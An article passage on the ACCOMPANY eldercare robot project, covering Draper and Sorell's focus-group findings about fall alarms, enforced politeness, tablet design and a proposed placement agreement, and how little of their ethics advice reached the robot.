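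Formal carers also opposed force on the practical ground that it does not work. Draper and colleagues point out that someone who objects to coercion only because it fails might accept it if it worked.

All the groups tended to regard persuasion as a human skill, and many participants doubted that a robot could do it. A carer can keep explaining why a walk matters, and can notice when someone is unable to do what she is asked. Participants expected users to switch off a robot that nagged. They saw an advantage in a machine that never loses patience, but some worried that it would wear people down instead of changing their minds. These doubts were about a robot that issued programmed prompts in an artificial voice, and they may not apply to one that can hold a real conversation.

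Carers were also too pessimistic about older people's attitudes. They tended to assume that older people disliked new technology and would reject a robot. The older participants had some misgivings, but they mostly discussed what the robot should do, and did not object to having one.

### Louis and the fall alert

Louis is 75 and falls about once a week. He can usually get up with the robot's help, but he recently lay on the floor for several hours and developed a bladder infection. His daughters-in-law, who already cook, clean and do laundry for him, took turns looking after him while he recovered. They now want the robot to alert them whenever he falls, but Louis does not want them to rush round each time.

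On this question, participants put safety ahead of autonomy. The predominant view in all the groups was that the robot should call for help after a fall even if Louis had told it not to. Most were willing to give him time to get up first, and a Dutch formal carer suggested an alarm if he stayed in the same place for ten minutes. Louis might also choose whom the robot alerted, but he could not tell it to alert nobody.

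Some participants pictured the robot as a person standing by while Louis lay on the floor, which they found shocking. Others thought of it as a safety net that nobody should be able to disable. Participants did not agree on how long the delay should be, and spoke vaguely of the point at which he would come to harm. Like Draper and Sorell's own threshold for overriding the user, this standard is hard to apply because a robot cannot easily tell when a fall will turn out to be serious.

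The story pushed people towards favouring the alert because it described an accident that an alert would have made less serious, and the extra work that followed for the family. Participants might have been more sympathetic to Louis if he had always managed to get up and his relatives had turned up for a dozen false alarms.

A formal carer in Hertfordshire would have told Louis that without the alert "we can't support you staying at home any more". Draper and Sorell present this as negotiation, but it is closer to an ultimatum, like the choice of "this or nothing" that worried them in 2012.

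Louis also uses the robot to send his blood pressure readings to his doctor. Many older participants were comfortable with doctors and nurses seeing such data, and one in Hertfordshire said there was otherwise no point in the robot collecting it. They were more divided about sharing it with relatives. A Dutch participant saw no reason to tell the daughters-in-law once the doctor had the readings. Formal carers also tended to think relatives should not have access. Jenkins and Draper were surprised that older people were the most willing to treat the robot as part of the healthcare team, because their own privacy was at stake. Some participants in Birmingham, however, called constant recording unethical or compared it to Big Brother.

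Formal carers had mixed feelings about monitoring. One liked that patients could not alter readings sent straight from the robot to the doctor. Others disliked that the robot might record *them*, and feared that someone could program it to turn against them. Draper and colleagues had little sympathy with this objection, because monitoring might also protect vulnerable people from bad care.

### Poker, relatives and the care triad

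Louis's family's second complaint is that he plays online poker through the robot and often loses. His daughters-in-law want the robot to block the site. Many participants replied that it was his money. Formal carers usually agreed, provided he had mental capacity, and some suspected that the family was protecting its inheritance. Some older participants were more sympathetic to the family. One French participant pointed out that the children have to deal with the consequences, and another in Hertfordshire imagined Louis losing his house.

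Participants who wanted to protect Louis from debt without denying his right to spend his money often resolved this conflict by treating the robot as a nurse. A nurse would not suggest a game of poker, so the robot need not offer one, and Louis could still gamble in some other way. When participants wanted the robot to obey, they thought of it as a servant or a mere machine. Jenkins and Draper observe that people tended to switch to whichever role best supported their view of the case.

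Agreeing on the robot's role did not settle how it should behave. In one French group of informal carers, a participant asked whether the robot was a household appliance or a carer, and another replied that it was "not a Moulinex mixer". The first concluded that a carer should do what the person asks, and the second added that it should also do what the person needs.

Jenkins and Draper used Louis's story to examine the care triad, which consists of the older person, the informal carers and the formal carers. They argue that helping an older person is often different from helping her carers, and that the carers' interests can also conflict with one another. In their example, a relative pours an older person a drink to keep the peace, and the resulting health problems make more work for someone else. A robot that reports the drink to the formal carers serves their interests over the relative's.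 If the robot takes over observations that relatives used to make but doesn't share the results with them, the relatives may feel that they rank below a machine, and so do less.

Participants did not treat all carers as equals. The daughters-in-law had taken away Louis's walking sticks so that he would use a safer frame, and most participants thought they should have consulted a doctor or nurse first. Several also wanted his sons to deal with him, although the daughters-in-law do the work in the story. Some thought this was a matter for direct relatives. Others said that a son could lift Louis more easily, that a son's help would be less awkward if Louis was undressed, or that Louis would listen to his sons. Because the sons are both direct relatives and men, it is unclear whether family ties or gender matters more, and Jenkins and Draper suggest swapping the sexes in the story to find out.

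Draper and Sorell concluded that carers' interests sometimes outweigh the older person's, and that a relatively trivial interest such as gambling for fun should give way if it threatens to leave a carer with debts. They would also allow short-term limits on a person's autonomy to protect it in the longer term. This gives carers' interests more weight than the original framework did, but someone has to decide which interests are trivial. Louis, for example, may see his evening poker as a good reason to stay at home. Draper and Sorell doubted that designers could resolve such power struggles without taking sides, and for the project's intended users they still saw reasons to favour the older person.

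## Turning the findings into design and terms of use

Draper and Sorell had to report by October 2014 whether the focus groups had changed their views. In D6.6, the last of their three reports to the Commission, they concluded that the framework "does not so much need revision as operationalization". They kept the six values and thought the remaining work was to turn them into settings on the robot and terms for bringing it into someone's home.

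Draper and Sorell considered adding cost-effectiveness as a seventh value, because participants had discussed whether the robot was worth the money. They decided against it, since public money will not pay for every robot. They also took up an observation from the project's French trials that users might come to treat the robot as a sort of pet. Doing some simple maintenance would give the user something to look after, and older people value giving care as well as receiving it.

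### An alarm the user cannot override

The list stayed the same, but the ranking changed more than the verdict suggests. In 2012 Draper and Sorell had suggested that a competent user could largely decide for herself what counted as an emergency, but in D6.6 they accepted a limit she cannot change. For falls, they adopted the rule most participants had favoured, which lets her adjust the delay before the robot calls for help and choose whom it calls, but not stop it from calling. They applied the same rule to medication, so the robot raises the alarm if missed doses become dangerous, whatever she has told it.

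Draper and Sorell reasoned partly that accidents burden other people. Someone who lies on the floor for hours may need much more care, and the relatives who provide it and the taxpayers who pay for it can reasonably ask her to keep the risk down. Draper and Sorell applied their earlier test to such arguments, asking whether the same restriction would be fair to a middle-aged adult. The compulsory alarm does not obviously pass this test. A middle-aged man with epilepsy who lives alone may also end up injured on the floor, but it would be unusual to insist that he keep an alarm he can't turn off.

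Draper and Sorell admitted in their conclusions that safety might matter more than they had supposed. This in effect changed their ranking of the values, though the list of values stayed the same. They softened the change by suggesting that the user could have a say before any fall, by agreeing with whoever installs the robot on what counts as a genuine emergency.

### The robot that expects good manners

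The ethicists worked on one of the project's engineering ideas. Siena's designers had built a touch-sensitive frame for the tablet, called Squeeze Me, which made the robot respond faster when the user squeezed harder. They had also given the robot a face, a simple mask drawn on the tablet's screen. *Using Robots to Modify Demanding or Impolite Behavior of Older People* (Draper and Sorell, 2014) describes how the mask looked annoyed if the user squeezed for every task instead of only urgent ones. This was partly meant to keep a person who might see few other people in touch with norms of politeness and patience.

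For the focus groups, the ethicists wrote a story with a much firmer robot. Nina is 70 and had a stroke two years ago. One side of her face droops slightly, and she has become irritable. She shouts at her daughter, who now dreads visiting, and two cleaners have refused to keep working for her, though she is usually polite to her friends. Her robot ignores requests made in a sharp or demanding tone and withdraws its help until she says please and thank you. Nina is furious and wants someone to reprogram it.

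Participants had mixed reactions to the programming, and those who objected did so for different reasons. Many suspected that the stroke had caused Nina's rudeness, in which case her family should put up with it and the robot should do as she asked. Others noticed that she was civil to her friends. Some said that being rude to a machine does not wrong it, and a few thought the robot would be an ideal outlet for her anger. An older participant in Birmingham objected to a robot treating a woman of seventy like a naughty child. Some feared that the robot would mistake an urgent request for a rude one. Other participants approved of the programming because they disliked rudeness of any kind, or because they thought a more pleasant Nina would keep her cleaners and see more of her daughter.

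Draper and Sorell were more favourable to the robot than many of their participants. They pointed out that if Nina cannot control her rudeness, it does not express her autonomy, so respect for autonomy is no reason to tolerate it. They also returned to their comparison with a physiotherapist, adding that the benefits must outweigh the harm, the harm must be as small as possible, and the patient must have agreed to the aim and the method. They argued that, with the same safeguards, it makes no difference whether a person or a machine applies the pressure. They concluded that a robot could enforce manners as part of a rehabilitation plan the user had agreed to, but granted that it might be better for Nina's daughter and cleaners to stand up for themselves.

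The comparison with physiotherapy holds only if Nina agreed, and the story does not mention that she did. It also fits poorly because physiotherapy normally benefits the patient, while much of the benefit of Nina's good manners goes to other people. Draper and Sorell reported the worry about urgent requests but did not answer it, although it applies directly to Squeeze Me. A hard squeeze signals urgency, and a user who has learned that squeezing annoys the robot may hesitate to squeeze when she really needs to.

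### A tablet that takes no for an answer

In D6.6, Draper and Sorell advised the engineers on the same tablet. They said the robot must accept "no" at least some of the time, depending on what the user is refusing. They thought the existing interface already did this fairly well, because it made suggestions and let the user ignore them, but they objected that it penalized refusal by showing a sad face.

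Draper and Sorell called it paternalistic for the robot's mask to look sad when a user refuses a drink. Empathy would mean entering into the user's emotions, and a user who doesn't want a drink is not sad about it. The sad face shows how a carer might feel about a patient who is not following a regime that is good for her, and the happy face sometimes rewards her for following it. Other uses came closer to empathy, such as a happy face when a parcel arrives or a sad one when a plant is knocked over, but Draper and Sorell found even these potentially infantilising. They recommended that the mask show only what the user would be likely to feel while the robot did something she wanted, which would rule out the sad face for refusals.

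Siena's team had a different purpose in mind for the face. According to ACCOMPANY's final report, the mask was meant to let the user share the *robot's* perspective, and the team had developed its expressions with six older people in a care home. On that view, a robot that looks sad about an untouched glass is working as intended. But Draper and Sorell have the better argument where the user has refused something, because a sad face makes refusing less pleasant without giving her a reason to drink.

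Draper and Sorell were not entirely consistent, however. In their paper about Nina, which they presented at a conference later the same month, they wrote that it is acceptable for the mask to show disapproval of choices that undermine rehabilitation or independence. The two positions can be reconciled if the paper is about what is permissible and D6.6 is about what would be better, but an engineer who read both would still not know whether to delete the sad face.

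The other recommendation was an "ask-me-later" option, so that a user willing to take her walk could do so after her programme finished. Designers could leave the option out where medical need fixed the time. Draper and Sorell also favoured reminders that respond to what the user has done over reminders that go off at a set hour. If the robot waits to see whether she takes her tablets, she has a chance to remember by herself, whereas if she relies on an alarm, she may stop trying. Responsive reminders require the robot to collect more information about her, which Draper and Sorell accepted as long as she kept control of it.

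Draper and Sorell were harder on what they called "let's do it together" coaxing, in which someone offers company instead of listening to why the other person doesn't want to do something. Offering an arm to a woman who is afraid of tripping in the park takes her fear seriously, but if she dislikes walking in the rain, offering to get wet with her doesn't address her objection. They suspected that a robot doing this might always be patronising, since it cannot appreciate the goal it claims to share. The criticism is serious because doing things together was ACCOMPANY's main method of re-ablement. The first year's script had a button labelled "close fridge door together". Draper and Sorell did not ask the engineers to drop the method, and it may suit Marie, who is afraid of falling, better than someone who just wants to sit down.

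### The placement agreement

Changes to the tablet could not settle how far a robot may push someone who has agreed to be pushed. Participants had often dealt with this by assuming that the older person must have accepted some terms when the robot arrived, and in 2012 Draper and Sorell had suggested something similar. In D6.6, Draper and Sorell developed the idea into a placement agreement between the older person and the body that installs the robot, such as a council, housing authority or health authority. It would work roughly as follows:

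1. The installing body explains why it is offering the robot and what the robot can do, ideally face to face.
2. It asks the person which of these functions would be useful to her, and tells her how she can refuse or stop co-operating with them.
3. She lives with the robot for a trial period, and perhaps then without it for a while, so that she knows what losing it would be like.
4. The two sides settle what data the robot keeps and who receives it. She can normally veto sharing with the installing body, with formal carers or with relatives, or with particular people among them.
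5. She may be able to pause the monitoring for short or clearly defined periods, for a private conversation for example.
6. If she repeatedly fails to co-operate, the installing body invites her to an interview, where she can see and discuss the evidence.
7. After that she may decide to co-operate, the two sides may correct a fault in the agreement, or the installing body may take the robot away.

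The agreement also gives the user some power. If the authority uses the robot to justify cutting her human visits, and she did not agree to that, she has grounds to return it and insist on care that does not reduce her contact with people.

Marie's case shows how this might work, though the numbers are illustrative because Draper and Sorell gave none. A health authority offers Marie a robot to help her leg ulcers heal and let her stay in her own home. She wants it to carry drinks and remind her about her antibiotics, and she agrees that it may suggest a walk three times a day. After four weeks with the robot and one without, she decides to have it back. Her nurse may see the record of her antibiotics but not of her walks. Marie can pause the monitoring for an hour when a friend visits, and the robot will call for help if she has been on the floor for ten minutes. Over the next month she turns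 down 70 of 90 walks, and the authority asks to see her. If she explains that walking hurts most in the mornings, they can move the walks to the afternoon. If she says she doesn't intend to walk, the authority may give the robot to someone else, and she would lose the drinks and reminders too.

But it is unclear how the authority would learn about the 70 refusals. Marie has kept the record of her walks private, and Draper and Sorell held that professionals should not use the robot to check a patient's story without her consent. They said that a patient with a robot should have as much scope for deception as one without. So Marie can keep telling her nurse that she is moving about, and the review never starts. The installing body could make sharing this one record a condition of having the robot, but the veto would then be weakest where Marie most wants to use it.

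The trial period also has problems. Draper and Sorell suggested that the options to refuse might become available only *after* a trial without them, so that the person discovers what the robot can do for her. During the trial she would have less control than the framework normally requires, and less than a patient, who can withdraw consent at any time. The trial would also have to be fairly long. In one of Twente's studies of long-term acceptance, described in ACCOMPANY's final report, a man treated a different robot as a friend during the first week, but the effect wore off over the second. He did not know that a hidden operator was choosing what the robot said. A two-week trial might have covered only the period when he was most enthusiastic.

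Pauses in monitoring could also help an abusive carer, who might force the user to switch the robot off. Draper and Sorell replied that the user might be no worse off than without a robot. They left open whether the robot's value in providing evidence of bad care justified taking away the off switch.

### Is the threat of removal compatible with free choice?

Draper and Sorell argued that Marie can be acting autonomously even if she walks to the window only because she is afraid of losing her robot. In their view, autonomy is compatible with hard choices and with accepting the consequences of one's actions. Nobody may force her to walk, but the authority may take back a robot she is not using for its purpose, even though she will miss its other functions, if the goals were reasonable and she understood them in advance. They compared her to someone who accepts a car on condition of giving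 the neighbours lifts. They also denied that she had an adaptive preference, which is a preference people form by settling for the little they can get, because they thought she had knowingly accepted some features she dislikes for the sake of others she wants.

In places Sorell and Draper went further, writing that a freely made agreement "trumps the lazy autonomous choice of the moment", and that it might not be wrong for the robot to take control if a user who had agreed to this resisted rehabilitation. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that neither the robot nor anyone else should compel the user to co-operate. The safer reading is that the agreement allows the robot to withhold some help and the authority to withdraw the robot, but does not permit force.

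The car comparison works for someone who can manage without the car, but Draper and Sorell define their user as someone who could not go on living independently without extra support. If the robot provides that support and nothing else is available, losing it may mean losing her home, so a condition attached to it puts her under much more pressure than a promise to drive the neighbours. Draper and Sorell partly recognised this when they said that someone would have to consider alternatives for people who could not accept the terms. They also repeated their suggestion of splitting the functions among several simpler robots. Marie could then give up the one that nags her about walking and keep the one that brings her water, which would answer the objection better than anything in the agreement.

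### How much of the advice reached the robot

Very little of D6.6 could have affected the machine that people tried. The French trials ended on 14 March 2014, the Dutch trials on 9 April and the British trials on 27 June, but Draper and Sorell did not submit D6.6 until 8 October. Earlier advice could have had more effect, but the project's account of its own decisions shows little sign that it did. In *Final report on scenarios and system functionality of the ACCOMPANY system*, Bedaf and Gelderblom (2014) list what influenced each year's script: the panels of older people and carers, the limits of what the engineers could build, two usability experts, and a log of how the system performed in tests at Zuyd. They do not mention the ethical framework or the discussions of Marie, Frank, Nina and Louis.

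For example, the second year's script already had a "remind me later" button beside the suggestion to go to the kitchen for a drink, a year before Draper and Sorell recommended such "ask-me-later" options. Bedaf and Gelderblom list the panel comments behind each step of the script, and those for this step include a request that the robot not be too forceful. The panel had met in 2012, before Draper and Sorell delivered their six values. So the engineers had reached the ethicists' conclusion on this point by asking users, though they had not made the option a general default.

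The same script kept the sad face, which appeared when the robot detected that the user had not drunk anything for three hours, and again later with the message "you should really drink something". Neither the yearly scripts nor the list of expressions in ACCOMPANY's final report includes the annoyed face, so the people who tested the robot may never have seen the feature behind Nina's story.

Draper and Sorell may still have had some informal influence. Their two universities reviewed ACCOMPANY's report on the second year's scenario in October 2013, and Bedaf, who helped write the scripts, worked with them on the focus groups and reviewed D6.6. But the engineers had trouble acting on anyone's feedback in time, and did not make the improvements suggested by the Dutch trials before taking the system to France.

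### The household as the user

The trials produced a finding that was awkward for the framework. Seventy-six people took part: 36 older people, 20 informal carers and 20 professionals. They tried the robot in the test homes rather than their own. In France, MADoPA recruited each older person together with the relative and the care worker who looked after her, and ran three or four rounds of tests.

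According to ACCOMPANY's final report, MADoPA concluded that the user of such a robot is a household rather than an individual, meaning the network of people who together keep the older person's daily life going, including carers who live elsewhere. These people find their own uses for the robot. If their abilities and jobs differ, a care worker, a daughter and the older person may each want something different from it. A couple who are equally fit and share everything may find only one use for it, or none, because neither has a task to hand over. MADoPA therefore advised developers to begin by asking who does what in the household and which activities the older person enjoys.

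MADoPA also drew up a list of favourable circumstances, including owning a bungalow, living in the suburbs and belonging to the upper class. The French trials had only 18 older participants, far too few to separate the effects of class, housing, health and family. The consortium also kept the full usage report confidential, so outsiders cannot check how MADoPA arrived at the list. The general point about households is more plausible because it is based on observing people who already depended on each other.

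Draper and Sorell can accept that several people use the robot without accepting that all of them should control it. A daughter may use her mother's telephone every week, but that does not entitle her to decide whom her mother calls. MADoPA also used "autonomy" differently, to mean a household's ability to cope. A household may cope very well because a daughter makes all the decisions, so this sense is closer to what Draper and Sorell call independence.

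The finding exposes a gap in the placement agreement, which has two parties, the older person and the installing body. Draper and Sorell said that the interests of informal carers should play some part in the negotiations, but they gave carers no defined place in the agreement and did not consider other people living in the home. If a care worker and a daughter will both instruct the robot, someone has to decide whose instructions take priority and what the robot records about each person. MADoPA submitted its usage report seven weeks before D6.6, but Draper and Sorell used the French results only for their remarks about pets and maintenance. The consortium's final report contains the conclusions that the user should be in charge and that the user is not an individual, but does not reconcile them.

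Draper and Sorell had considered presence the robot's main advantage over telecare. In 36 questionnaires from the trials, people rated their enjoyment at an average of 4.02 out of 5 but the robot's social presence at only 2.90, and at 2.53 in France. People seem to have enjoyed the robot more than they felt it was company, though social presence as defined in the questionnaire is not quite the same as no longer feeling alone, and a short session in a test home is a poor way to measure either.

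### Standards, successors and later research

ACCOMPANY's clearest claim to outside influence is its contribution to ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots published in 2014. The project partners reported safety problems from their user tests to the group that wrote the standard, and an expert from that group examined the ACCOMPANY system for hazards. This influence came from the trials and the engineers. Draper and Sorell thought safety already took too much priority over everything else in the development of social robots, and they wanted older people to be able to consent to some discomfort and risk.

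Fraunhofer also credited the project with shaping its next robot, Care-O-bot 4, including its stability, size and sensor placement. It had concluded that no single design could meet older people's varied needs at a reasonable cost, so it made the new robot modular. In 2014 it expected a spin-off company to sell the robot. It had also used ACCOMPANY's software and experience in 2013 to build Mobina, a much smaller emergency robot priced below €1,000. The modular design and the smaller robot are consistent with Draper and Sorell's doubts about one expensive machine that does everything, but Fraunhofer gave functional and economic reasons for them and did not mention the ethics work.

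The placement agreement had no comparable outlet. The consortium expected the ethics findings to be useful mainly to researchers and to some extent to policy makers, and its own trials took place in test homes, where no such agreement was needed. Among researchers, the values attracted more attention than the terms of use. The 2012 report that proposed them received 663 of the 1,213 full downloads of project documents in 2013, according to ACCOMPANY's *Dissemination report*. By July 2026, Scopus listed five citations of Draper and Sorell's paper on Nina. Interest in the robots themselves continued. In *Personal Robot Technologies to Support Older People Living Independently*, Petrie, Samaddar and Chen reviewed research from 2013 to 2023 and still described robots as an important part of the expected answer to a shortage of younger carers. Kropf was still using Care-O-bot as an example in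 2025.
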